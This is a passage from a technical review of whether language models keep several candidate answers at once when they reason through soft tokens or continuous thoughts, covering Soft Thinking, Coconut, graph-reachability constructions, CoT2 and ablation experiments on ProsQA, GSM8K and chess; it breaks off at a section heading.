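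The depth at which the blend disappears varies between models, so the 38% found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not a general figure. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score fell to 0.820 after one layer, 0.507 a quarter of the way through, 0.464 at the halfway point and 0.332 at the end. About three-quarters of the loss happened in the first quarter of the network. Gemma-4-E4B's score fell to 0.385 a quarter of the way through and then partly recovered.

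Backour also ran a test that closely resembles a two-step question. The model received a blend of three things with obvious colours, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and had to name the blend's colour. Marginalising over the three would give 50% red, 25% green and 25% blue. Averaged over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the prediction was 99.5% red. A finer set of 325 blends gave nearly pure colours almost everywhere, with abrupt boundaries between them.

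### How the feedback loop distorts a mixture

Reasoning in soft tokens has a further difficulty, because each output becomes the next input. Backour shows that this loop would distort a mixture even if the layers preserved it perfectly. Suppose candidate A leads to next-token probabilities q_A and candidate B to q_B, and the final hidden state is an exact blend with weight w on A. The logits are then blended in the same proportions, and the softmax turns them into

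q_w(y) ∝ q_A(y)^w · q_B(y)^(1 − w).

This is a geometric average of the two distributions, whereas marginalising requires the arithmetic average, w q_A(y) + (1 − w) q_B(y).

Suppose A has a weight of 0.60 and makes "franc" 99% likely, while B makes "peso" 99% likely. Marginalising gives "franc" a probability of about 0.60, but the geometric average gives it 0.71. If 0.71 becomes A's weight in the next soft token, and each candidate again makes its own continuation 99% likely, A's weight rises to 0.88 at the second step and 0.97 at the third.

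If the candidates disagree only mildly, the opposite happens. When each favours its own continuation by 70% to 30%, a weight of 0.60 shrinks to 0.54 and a weight of 0.40 grows to 0.46. Repeated steps bring both towards 0.50, so the record of which candidate was ahead disappears. In general, if u = 2w − 1, each step gives

u′ = tanh((b + L u)/2).

Each candidate gives some log-odds for A's continuation over B's. L is half the difference between these two log-odds, and b is their average. When b is zero, the loop amplifies small differences if L is above 2 and erases them if L is below 2. At L = 2, each candidate gives its own continuation a probability of about 88%.

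Backour measured L over 50 steps for 1,000 items in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. L was mostly above 2, and b was much smaller. In these runs, the model processed the two candidates separately and Backour blended only their logits. The measurements therefore isolate the effect of the loop, which in practice would add to the damage done by the layers. Correcting the loop's effect would be hard because the right correction depends on the context. Backour proves that keeping the weights of K candidates steady can require at least K − 1 separate pieces of information about the context.

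Geometric averaging still differs from committing to one candidate. In the currency example, where each country makes its own currency 99% likely, it gives "peso" a probability of 0.71, so B and C together still outweigh A. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of behaviour in diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. In all four models tested, predictions from soft tokens were closer to a multiplicative mixture of the candidates' predictions than to an additive one. Such a model could use several candidates without marginalising over them.

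### Adding randomness

Wu and colleagues' remedy for Soft Thinking was to add noise to the weights. Their best version, the Gumbel-Softmax method, draws a random number g_i for each token i and sets its weight to

y_i = exp((g_i + log p_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp((g_k + log p_k)/τ).

At a very low temperature τ, nearly all the weight goes to one token, and each token is chosen as often as in ordinary sampling. A higher τ spreads the weight over more tokens. The experiments used τ = 0.5. The table shows average scores on eight maths, science and coding benchmarks. Greedy reasoning always takes the most probable token.

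| Model | Written, sampled | Written, greedy | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Plain Soft Thinking did worse than sampled text in all three models. Adding noise raised its score above that of sampled text by about one point or less. Wu and colleagues leave Cold Stop out of their definition of the method, which may account for part of the difference between their results and those of Zhang and colleagues.

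This remedy could work without making the models explore several paths within a single run. If a model follows the token with the most weight, noise changes which token that is, so repeated runs take different paths, as in ordinary sampling. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) accepts the view that models are single-threaded and uses reinforcement learning to train them on noisy soft tokens. Wu and colleagues had doubted that reinforcement learning alone could produce parallel reasoning, because it has to start from what the base model can already do.

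A later comparison shows how much variety the noise adds. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, gave a version of GPT-2 up to 512 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With plain Soft Thinking, the model solved 48.4% of the problems in one attempt and 48.5% in 512. The extra attempts barely helped because they all started from the same soft reasoning. With 512 attempts, the model solved 81.6% using Gumbel noise and 89.5% using written reasoning. If the soft reasoning had kept several possible answers open, sampling from it hundreds of times should have turned up more of them.

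Kim and colleagues propose sampling a complete sequence of continuous vectors for each attempt. Their model reached 78.6% on GSM8K with six vectors per attempt. On the harder MATH500, it reached 43.4%, compared with 43.5% for written reasoning and 34.6% for noisy soft tokens, but it was less accurate than both on a single attempt. This design spreads the alternatives across attempts, so no hidden state has to contain more than one.

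### Blends and real uncertainty

There is strong evidence that pretrained models preserve blended embeddings poorly, but it is much weaker evidence about candidates that a model works out for itself. Low entropy at the output doesn't show that the middle layers contain only one candidate. Two candidate countries can share a currency, and in written reasoning the next token is often easy to predict even when parts of the problem are unsettled. The projection used for the blended countries and in Backour's study measures the hidden state directly, but only along the line between two pure states, so information about the losing candidate could survive in other directions.

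A blended embedding is also unlike ordinary text, where each position holds one token. A network that receives an embedding halfway between "France" and "Japan" may do best to treat it as a corrupted version of one of them and use context to correct it. The role of the surrounding sentence in the country experiment fits this explanation, as does QwQ-32B's ability to work with three equally weighted tokens. Uncertainty about a writer's birthplace comes instead from incomplete evidence about a fact, since every word of the question is clear. Correcting the input would not remove that uncertainty, and preserving the uncertainty would often improve the model's predictions.

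Models do sometimes keep such uncertainty. Dai and colleagues found graded beliefs in Qwen-3-1.7B, which had inferred them from ordinary tokens. If blends worked the same way as inferred beliefs, Backour's results would suggest a collapse in the later Qwen3.5 models. But the two may work differently, because a straight-line average can distort a curved representation, as in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment.

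The J-lens also showed several candidates when Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced them itself. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For ten possible answers, they compared the J-lens scores just before the reply with the model's output logits. The two rankings were usually similar, and they became more similar through the later middle layers. The lens had therefore picked up a ranking of several sports, including ones the model was not going to name. However, these were candidates for the next word, and the model didn't have to work out anything further from them.

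## How could one vector search many reasoning paths?

Pretrained models preserve blended inputs poorly, but their training never required them to do better. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that trains a model to use its final hidden state as its next input without first converting it to a token. A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought. The clearest theoretical argument that a continuous thought can do something a written token can't involves finding a path through a graph.

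### Reachability

A directed graph consists of nodes and one-way edges between them. The reachability problem is to determine whether a path of edges leads from one node to another. Many reasoning questions have this form. For example, if we know that every heron is a bird and every bird is an animal, we can check whether herons are animals by looking for a path from "heron" to "animal". The nodes along the way are intermediate answers, and when several edges leave a node, the node each edge leads to is a candidate for the next intermediate answer.

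A written chain of thought usually names one node at a time and has to backtrack at dead ends. Breadth-first search avoids this by keeping every node found so far and adding, in each round, all nodes one edge further on. The newest nodes are called the frontier. The number of rounds never exceeds the graph's diameter, which is the largest distance, in edges, between any two nodes.

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) designed a two-layer transformer that carries out one round of this search with each continuous thought. Its prompt lists the edges, two possible destinations and a starting node. Exactly one destination is reachable, and the model has to identify it.

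### How the construction works

Every node v has its own token, with an embedding u_v of length 1 at right angles to all the others. After c rounds, the continuous thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable in at most c steps and |V_c| is its size. The dot product of t_c with a node's embedding is 1/√|V_c| if the search has reached that node and zero if it hasn't.

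Each edge in the prompt ends with a marker token. In the first layer, attention copies the edge's source and endpoint into separate blocks of coordinates at that token's position.

The second layer takes the dot product of the current thought with the source of every edge. This is positive only if the thought already contains that source, so nearly all the attention goes to edges that start at nodes in the thought. The layer adds the endpoints of those edges to the thought. A multi-layer perceptron then sets each node's weight to 1 if it is above a small threshold and to 0 otherwise, and a final step rescales the vector to length 1.

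An example graph has six nodes and the edges R→A, R→B, A→C, B→C, B→D and E→C. The search starts at R, and the possible destinations are D and E.

| | R | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1, after attention | 1 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First thought | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2, after attention | 0.577 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0 |
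| Second thought | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0 |

In round 1, two edges leave R, and each gets half the attention. The construction stores endpoints at 1/√3 of full length, so A and B each receive 0.5/√3, or 0.289. In round 2, five edges leave R, A and B, and each adds 0.2/√3, or 0.115, to its endpoint. C receives this amount twice. The edge E→C gets almost no attention because E isn't in the thought. The threshold is 1/(4 × 6), about 0.042, so all five reached nodes exceed it.

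To answer, the model adds the two destinations named in the question to the final thought. D has a raw weight of 2 because the search reached it and it is a named destination. E, R, A, B, C and the marker that prompts the answer each have a weight of 1. After rescaling, D has 0.632 and each of the others has 0.316, so the model answers D. A written chain that began R, A, C would have had to backtrack to reach D.

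This vector records which nodes the search has reached but not the paths it took. C appears once although two paths lead to it, and the vector doesn't show that the search reached D through B. The threshold also erases differences in weight. If the candidates were the three countries from the currency example, it would turn 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 into three equal weights. This doesn't affect reachability, which depends only on whether at least one path exists. The construction therefore proves that a network can compute with many candidates in one vector, but not that it can marginalise over them.

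### The theorem, and what it is compared with

The theorem fixes a maximum length for the input, including the continuous thoughts. It states that one set of weights for a two-layer transformer, with a width proportional to the vocabulary size, gives the correct destination for every directed graph up to a maximum number of nodes. That maximum must be smaller than the vocabulary. Exactly one of the two destinations must be reachable, and the number of continuous thoughts must exceed the graph's diameter. (The set of reached nodes is already complete when the two are equal.)

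Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal in which a model with a fixed number of layers uses on the order of n² tokens of written reasoning for a graph with n nodes. For a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 6, that is about 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, compared with six or seven continuous thoughts.

The n² figure is an upper bound. That many tokens are enough, but a cleverer written procedure might need far fewer, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether one exists. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, appear to be mistaken in calling the n² result a lower bound, which would rule out a faster one. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) also gives a written search that takes at most on the order of n² steps.

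Shorter written searches exist in some settings. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes transformers trained to write out a search whose length grows with the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of nodes, n. They reached perfect accuracy on graphs with 5 to 35 nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges, that formula gives about 20,000, compared with 1,000,000 for n². The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of written steps, but for idealised transformers in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position.

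Counting steps also favours continuous thoughts because each one holds much more information than a token. A written breadth-first search lists every node it reaches, one token at a time, while a single vector in the construction records whether each node has been reached.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) found a similar difference in trained models. On a connectivity task with graphs of size 32, a looped transformer was 95.8% accurate after four loops and 99.0% after six. Written reasoning reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. However, each loop updates the hidden states at every position, so this model had much more capacity for its search than a single vector provides.

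### What happens when the vector fills up

Embeddings can all be at right angles to each other only if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. The construction uses three blocks of that size, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require more than 150,000 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a real network could compress the blocks by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

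Compression causes interference. Reading node w from a thought that contains k nodes gives

t · u_w = (1/√k) × (1 if the thought contains w, otherwise 0, plus the sum of u_v · u_w over the other nodes v).

With random directions in d dimensions, the final sum is typically around √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the same order of magnitude for interference between k active features. In a model with 768 dimensions, that is 0.08 for 5 nodes, 0.26 for 50 and 0.51 for 200, compared with a signal of 1 for a node the search has reached. If the threshold were halfway between 0 and 1, about one in 40 unreached nodes would pass it by chance when the thought contained 50 nodes, and about one in six when it contained 200. The next round would then follow edges from those unreached nodes and could arrive at the wrong destination.

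Frontiers can grow quickly. If two edges leave every node and no paths meet, the search has reached 127 nodes after six rounds and 255 after seven.

Attention also becomes harder to direct as the thought contains more nodes. In the construction, an edge from a reached node has an attention score τ/√(3|V_c|) higher than an irrelevant edge, where τ is a fixed constant and |V_c| is the number of nodes in the thought. With τ = 20, the relevant edge gets about 100,000 times as much attention as the irrelevant one when the thought contains one node, but only 10 times as much when it contains 25. The weights therefore have to suit the largest graph the model will process, which is why the theorem fixes a maximum size.

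The final readout is also easy, because the question names two options and only one is reachable. If both were reachable, they would tie with each other, and if neither were, they would tie with every node the search had reached. A question about the currency of a writer's country doesn't come with two options, so the model would need some other way to choose among the candidates in its vector.

### Tracking weighted sums

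*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) studies CoT2, a method in which the candidates do have different weights. Like Soft Thinking, CoT2 feeds weighted averages of token embeddings back into the model, but it also trains the model to use them.

In their minimum non-negative sum task, the model gets a list of numbers and has to put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the possible sums are 2 and −2 after the first number, and 3, 1, −1 and −3 after the second. The best total is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. A model that kept its running sum close to zero would choose 1 or −1 after the second number, and the best total it could then reach is 3.

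With a full budget, the training target for the first thought is half "2" and half "−2". The target for the second gives each of the four sums a weight of one quarter, and the final target is "1". Smaller budgets include only the paths whose totals end closest to zero, and a budget of one path gives the ordinary written reasoning "−2, −3, 1". If several paths lead to the same sum, their weights add up. The vector therefore records the share of paths that reach each number, information that the breadth-first construction discards.

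On lists of four digits, a small transformer with 32 dimensions was correct 98.9% of the time with CoT2 and 84.9% with written reasoning. The comparison somewhat favors CoT2, because the CoT2 model saw all 16 paths per problem in training, while the written-reasoning model saw only one correct path. When the transformer had 16 dimensions, tracking eight paths worked better than tracking all 16.

Gozeten and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task by giving each possible sum its own pair of coordinates. This saves steps but uses more space. Because n numbers have 2ⁿ combinations of signs, this part of the vector needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ coordinates, which is 32 for four numbers and more than two million for twenty. A more compact code could use fewer, but they show that reliably recovering B candidates out of v possible ones requires a width at least on the order of B log(v/B).

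Their comparison with repeated written reasoning rests on a strong assumption, which is that the model treats a mixture of tokens linearly:

p(next | Σ_j α_j e_j) = Σ_j α_j p(next | e_j).

Here e_j is the embedding of token j and α_j is its weight. They also assume that the next step depends only on the question and the latest thought. The distribution after m steps is then

α_m = α₁ M₁ M₂ … M_{m−1},

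where each matrix M contains the probabilities of moving from one token to another. This is marginalising, repeated at every step. But linearity is exactly what Backour and the experiment with blended countries found pretrained models to lack. The result shows what a linear model would achieve and leaves open whether training produces one.

One variant of CoT2 draws K tokens at random at each step and feeds back the average of their embeddings. With K = 1 this is ordinary written reasoning, and as K grows it approaches the full weighted average. Under the same assumptions, the number of runs needed to estimate the final distribution to within ε grows as 1/(Kε²), so one run with K = 10 can replace roughly ten written runs. The ten paths aren't independent, because they mix at every step, so the expected squared error can be up to 2 − 1/K times that of separate written runs, or 1.9 times for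 K = 10.

However, a vector that mixes several tokens does not necessarily contain rival candidates. In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) prove that one continuous thought can carry out each round of a breadth-first search. But they train the model's thoughts to encode stretches of written reasoning such as "5+3=8", whose tokens all belong to a single line of reasoning, and they weight the tokens to preserve their order.

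### Will training find these solutions?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, may not find them. For example, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues saw signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch.

Coconut's training examples show just one correct path, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to keep the others. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation based on a single number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges that leave the nodes it contains. In their simplified transformer, node v has the following weight in the next thought:

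β_v = λ_v + μ Σ λ_u, summed over nodes u with an edge to v,

where λ is a node's weight in the current thought. During training, μ changes in proportion to d\* − F(μ). Here d\* is the number of edges that lead from nodes in the thought to the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of that number over the model's current predictions. Stronger attention favours nodes with many incoming edges, so F rises with μ. If some other node has more incoming edges than the correct one, μ eventually stops growing. If the correct node has the most, μ grows without limit.

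In the six-node graph, D is the correct node in round 2 and has one incoming edge, while C has two. With starting weights of 0.577 on R, A and B, μ settles at about 0.89. The next thought has weights of 0.58 on R, 1.09 on A and B, 1.02 on C and 0.51 on D. If the model turned these weights into probabilities with a softmax, C would be 1.7 times as likely as D. With μ = 10, C would be more than 300 times as likely. Zhu and colleagues also analyse a loss that rewards the model for predicting any reachable node, and under that loss μ always grows without limit.

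They conclude that the limit on μ produces superposition, but the link is less direct because their formula gives C exactly twice D's weight whatever the value of μ. A large μ makes C dominate only after a softmax, and a continuous thought skips the softmax at the output. The limit could still matter through the softmax inside attention, but their analysis replaces that softmax with a linear function. The analysis also assumes that the first layer already copies edges correctly.

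In a trained two-layer transformer, the attention advantage of frontier edges levelled off at around 60, as predicted, but it kept rising with a variant of the loss that rewards any reachable node. The model also continued the search in its third and fourth thoughts, although it was trained on at most two.

The construction used equal weights, but the weights in the learned vectors were far from equal. In one training run for *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues measured the dot products between thoughts and node embeddings. For the first thought, the average was 6.41 for nodes on the correct path and 5.09 for all frontier nodes. For the fourth, the averages were 9.48 and 2.27. Other candidates were still present, but the model increasingly favoured nodes on the correct path.

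Gu and Fu prove that gradient descent can find the equal-weight vector, for a simplified transformer on sparse random graphs, if the loss is applied to the vector after every step. If the loss is applied only to the last vector, the training signal for early steps weakens. With two edges leaving each node and ten steps, their formula makes it 16 times weaker at the first step. In a three-step experiment, the last vector's cosine similarity to the equal-weight vector was 0.69 with the loss at every step and 0.37 with it only at the end, so even the better method fell well short of 1. Coconut also trains in stages with a target for each step, but each target is a single node.

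Reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct final answers, can make a model commit more strongly to one candidate. Gozeten and colleagues applied it to a 24-dimensional model that had first learned the sum task from written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to 49.0% when the model sampled one token per step, 52.6% when it mixed three, and 49.7% when it mixed six, so most of the gain didn't depend on mixing tokens. The entropy of the model's predictions fell at every step in all three cases. In a 32-dimensional model, entropy rose at the third step when the model mixed three or six tokens, perhaps because keeping several sums open still helped there.

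## Do models trained on continuous thoughts explore several paths?

A small transformer can in principle run a breadth-first search with continuous thoughts, but a trained model may solve the same problems differently. Most experiments on this question use Coconut or methods derived from it.

### How Coconut works

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built Coconut from GPT-2, a small pretrained model. A special token after the question switches the model from text to continuous thoughts, and a second one switches it back after a fixed number of thoughts.

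Training begins with ordinary written reasoning and removes it in stages. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps. With one thought per step, the loss is

−log P(y_{k+1}, …, y_K, a | Q, z₁, …, z_k),

where Q is the question, the y's are the K written steps, the z's are the thoughts and a is the answer. By the last stage, no written steps remain. The loss never requires a thought to encode the step it replaced, only to help predict the text that follows. A thought could therefore contain several candidate steps, but the loss does not ask for that either.

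Hao and colleagues also created ProsQA, a set of reachability problems about invented categories. In one problem, Tom is a terpus and a dumpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. The model has to decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The graphs average 23 nodes and 36 edges. The shortest path to the right answer averages 3.8 edges, and no path leads to the wrong answer.

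The table compares Coconut with several alternatives on ProsQA and on the school maths questions in GSM8K. A pause token is a filler token whose embedding the model learns in training, so the model does not feed a hidden state back in as input.

| Training method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut without the staged curriculum | 76.1% | 14.4% |
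| Same curriculum, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same curriculum, nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |

On ProsQA, Coconut and the two versions without continuous thoughts all score almost 20 points higher than written reasoning, so nearly all of the gain comes from the curriculum. On GSM8K, feeding the hidden states back adds ten points over pause tokens, but written reasoning still scores higher.

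### The evidence for breadth-first search

To find out what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues ended the latent mode early and made the model write out the rest of its reasoning. They recorded how likely the model was to name each category first. In one problem, four categories were one step away from a person called Alex. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87, and the path to it went through "grimpus" instead of "lempus".

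Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several candidates after the first thought and eliminates the wrong ones later. Across the test set, the model spread probability more evenly over the three leading candidates after the first thought than after the second.

Such a pattern could have other causes. ProsQA problems have 1.6 shortest paths on average. If two equally short paths start with different categories, a model that has already solved the problem should still divide its probability between them. The measurement also requires the model to write its next step, which the middle stages of the curriculum trained it to do. The candidates might therefore arise when the model returns to text, even if the thought itself contained only the answer.

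*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., June 2026) repeated the measurement with controls. Like Coconut, a model trained with pause tokens under the same curriculum put more and more probability on nodes that lead to the target. This model had no thoughts to feed back, so the pattern does not require a search that advances from one thought to the next. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but trained on a randomly chosen other stage 30% of the time showed the opposite pattern. The pattern seems to depend more on the curriculum than on the feedback.

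Aswal and colleagues also found that Coconut's thoughts barely changed from step to step on ProsQA. Copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any rule they fitted. Such small changes are hard to reconcile with a search that adds new nodes in every round. However, they found more change in the few directions that most affected the loss.

*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that Coconut's states spread out in later steps, and argues from this that Coconut keeps all its reasoning trajectories at once and continues to expand them. But states can spread out even if each one contains a single path.

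### What happens without the thoughts

If Coconut uses its thoughts to search, removing them should stop it from finding the answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained four pretrained models with Coconut's curriculum, removed all the thoughts, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two possible answers to each ProsQA question.

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
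| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Aswal and colleagues got nearly the same result with their own GPT-2 version, whose accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also applied the model's output matrix to the hidden states at each reasoning position. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next node had the highest probability at first, and the target became more probable only at the last step. In Coconut, the target had the highest probability from the first step. They conclude that the Coconut model had learned a shortcut, finding the answer in a single pass and then copying it through the thoughts. This would also explain why the thoughts barely changed.

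The thoughts may still matter for a few questions. GPT-2 answered 17 of 500 test questions correctly with its thoughts but incorrectly without them. For those questions, the target had only about 25% to 35% of the probability during the thoughts.

"Shortcut" here means that the model doesn't need its thoughts, not that it guesses from superficial clues. GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the average shortest path has fewer than four edges, so the model could in principle follow several paths inside its layers before it produces any thought. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not investigate this possibility. Their result is evidence against search through continuous thoughts, but it doesn't explain how the model finds the answer in one pass.

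### Models trained from scratch

The results differed when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from random weights. They used a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens and trained the models to name the i-th node on the path after i thoughts. In a two-layer model, the correct next node had the highest probability at each intermediate step, but its wrong neighbours also had a substantial share. Removing the thoughts cut the model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

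The size of that drop is misleading. Choosing at random between the two destinations would give about 50%, so a model that scores 13.8% is probably not choosing between them. Training had linked the number of thoughts to the position of the node the model should name, so with no thoughts it may have named a node near the start of the path. A fairer test would replace the thoughts with those from another problem of the same length, because the number of thoughts would still indicate which position to name.

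The result also varies between training runs. Each cell in this table shows accuracy with thoughts, then without, averaged over three random seeds. The table first covers models with a width of 768 (the number of values in each hidden state), then models of different widths that all have about 15 million parameters.

| Layers | Width 768 | About 15 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% / 30.9% | 96.0% / 30.9% (width 768) |
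| 4 | 96.9% / 33.2% | 91.8% / 39.7% (width 544) |
| 8 | 83.4% / 67.9% | 81.6% / 73.2% (width 384) |
| 12 | 71.7% / 54.4% | 72.4% / 70.0% (width 320) |

Without thoughts, the standard deviation was 25 points for the four-layer models of width 768 and 23 points for the twelve-layer ones, and one of the four-layer models scored 61.8%.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models of equal size and found that two wide layers scored 96.0% and twelve narrow ones 72.4%. Adding layers seems to account for most of this drop, since twelve layers did just as badly at the full width of 768. This weakens their conclusion that width matters much more than depth.

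A separate experiment varied the width of two-layer models. Accuracy was 64.9% at width 64, 75.4% at 256, 91.6% at 384 and 96.7% at 768. This fits the idea that a vector needs enough dimensions to hold many nodes without interference. The graphs had about 28 nodes, and the theoretical minimum width is on the order of that number, but the models needed more than ten times that width to exceed 90% accuracy. Wider models also have more parameters, so the improvement may not come only from using larger vectors for each thought.

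Depth may also explain part of the difference between the fine-tuned models and those trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that something about pretraining or fine-tuning encourages the shortcut, and say that adding layers does not encourage it. But in their results from three seeds, the eight- and twelve-layer models relied much less on their thoughts than the shallow ones did. The target also appeared early in the deeper models' readouts, with no progression through the intermediate nodes. A model with enough layers to solve the problem in one pass has little need to use its thoughts, whether or not it was pretrained.

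### Parallel search or uncertainty about the next step?

The two-layer models split probability between the correct next node and competing nodes, and they seem to depend on their continuous thoughts. This is the best evidence for parallel search in a trained Coconut model, but the same probabilities could simply reflect uncertainty about which node is correct.

In the six-node graph from the previous section, R leads to A and B. Both lead to C, but only B leads to D, the correct destination. Suppose the first thought gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. The model was trained to predict the correct next node, and if it can't yet determine which one is correct, dividing the probability between them is the best way to reduce the loss. It would divide the probability even if it didn't use the thought later and worked out the second step from the question again. In a parallel search, the model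 would instead compute the second thought from both A and B.

Removing only B from the first thought could distinguish these explanations. If the model is searching, D should lose weight in the second thought because only B leads to it, while C should remain because A also leads there. If the probabilities only express uncertainty, D should be largely unaffected. The experimenter would also have to remove B from the hidden states at earlier positions, since attention could otherwise retrieve it. As a second check, the experimenter could add a node that the search hasn't reached, which should make that node's successors appear.

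The interventions discussed here remove whole thoughts, disturb them or push them towards an answer, so they show whether a thought affects the answer but not whether a rival candidate inside it does. The fine-tuned models would also be poor subjects for testing the effect of a rival candidate, because their answers hardly depend on the thoughts.

Counting candidates by the mathematical structure of a thought wouldn't settle the question either. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) studies a model whose thoughts pass through a square matrix. The matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it uses, but the paper points out that superposed features can lie at small angles to each other without raising the rank, so a low-rank matrix could still contain many candidates.

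### Arithmetic and chess

Continuous thoughts matter more in arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues tested Coconut alongside CODI, an alternative to the staged curriculum (Shen, Yan and colleagues, *CODI*, 2025). In CODI, one model learns both to write out its reasoning and to replace it with six continuous thoughts. Training pulls the hidden state at the answer when the model uses continuous thoughts towards the corresponding state when it writes out its reasoning (*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, 2026). With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with Coconut's 34.1%.

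In Aswal and colleagues' experiments, removing the thoughts had these effects on accuracy:

| Model | ProsQA, with / without | GSM8K, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed-up stages | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |

Coconut's 7.7% on GSM8K is lower than the 16.5% scored by Hao and colleagues' answers-only model, so part of the drop may come from running Coconut in a format it can no longer handle well. The version with mixed-up stages improved without thoughts, perhaps because its training had continued to include written reasoning and it reverted to that.

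A second experiment avoids the problem of format. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a different problem and then inserted hidden states from the original run. On GSM8K, inserting the states at all the thought positions brought Coconut and CODI closest to their original output. On ProsQA, this had no effect. In arithmetic, therefore, the thoughts contain information about the particular problem, and the models use it.

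However, Coconut needs its thoughts for arithmetic, and those thoughts show little sign of superposition. When Aswal and colleagues applied the output matrix to them, they rarely found two or more intermediate results in the same thought. Even those would have been successive results of a single calculation, not rival answers. Several candidates are hardest to see in arithmetic and easiest to see on ProsQA, where Coconut doesn't need its thoughts. This fits poorly with the claim that continuous thoughts are useful because they explore several paths, although this readout might miss a weaker candidate.

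In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about what continuous thoughts do. They applied Coconut and CODI to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first changed 8.7%. Rotating an early thought towards an answer changed 21.5% of answers. Moving it one small step in the direction that most increased the correct answer's probability changed 24.1%.

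The edits changed more answers than removal did, but the experimenters chose the edits for their effect on the answer. The results therefore show that the model responds to its thoughts, not that the thoughts normally have that much influence or that they contained the new answer before the edit. When Chang and colleagues transplanted a complete sequence of thoughts from one problem to another, only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. They argue that the transplanted thoughts still tended to shift probabilities towards the first problem's answer, but the average shift was small.

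*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, July 2026) tested continuous thoughts in chess. A 14-billion-parameter model learned to replace its written explanations with continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning then raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing every thought with one fixed vector, or with random noise of similar size, made no difference, and removing the thoughts did slight damage. Only setting them to exactly zero did severe damage, reducing the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

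A vector that is the same for every board position can't contain candidate moves for a particular one, and the model evidently didn't need such candidates to choose a legal move. Kshirsagar concludes that training with thoughts mainly improved the model's weights. Legality is a weak test of search, though, because a player can tell that a move is legal without comparing it with any other. Comparing alternatives would help more with finding the move preferred by the chess engine Stockfish, but the model's rate of agreement with Stockfish stayed about the same throughout training.

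### Learning from several reasoning chains

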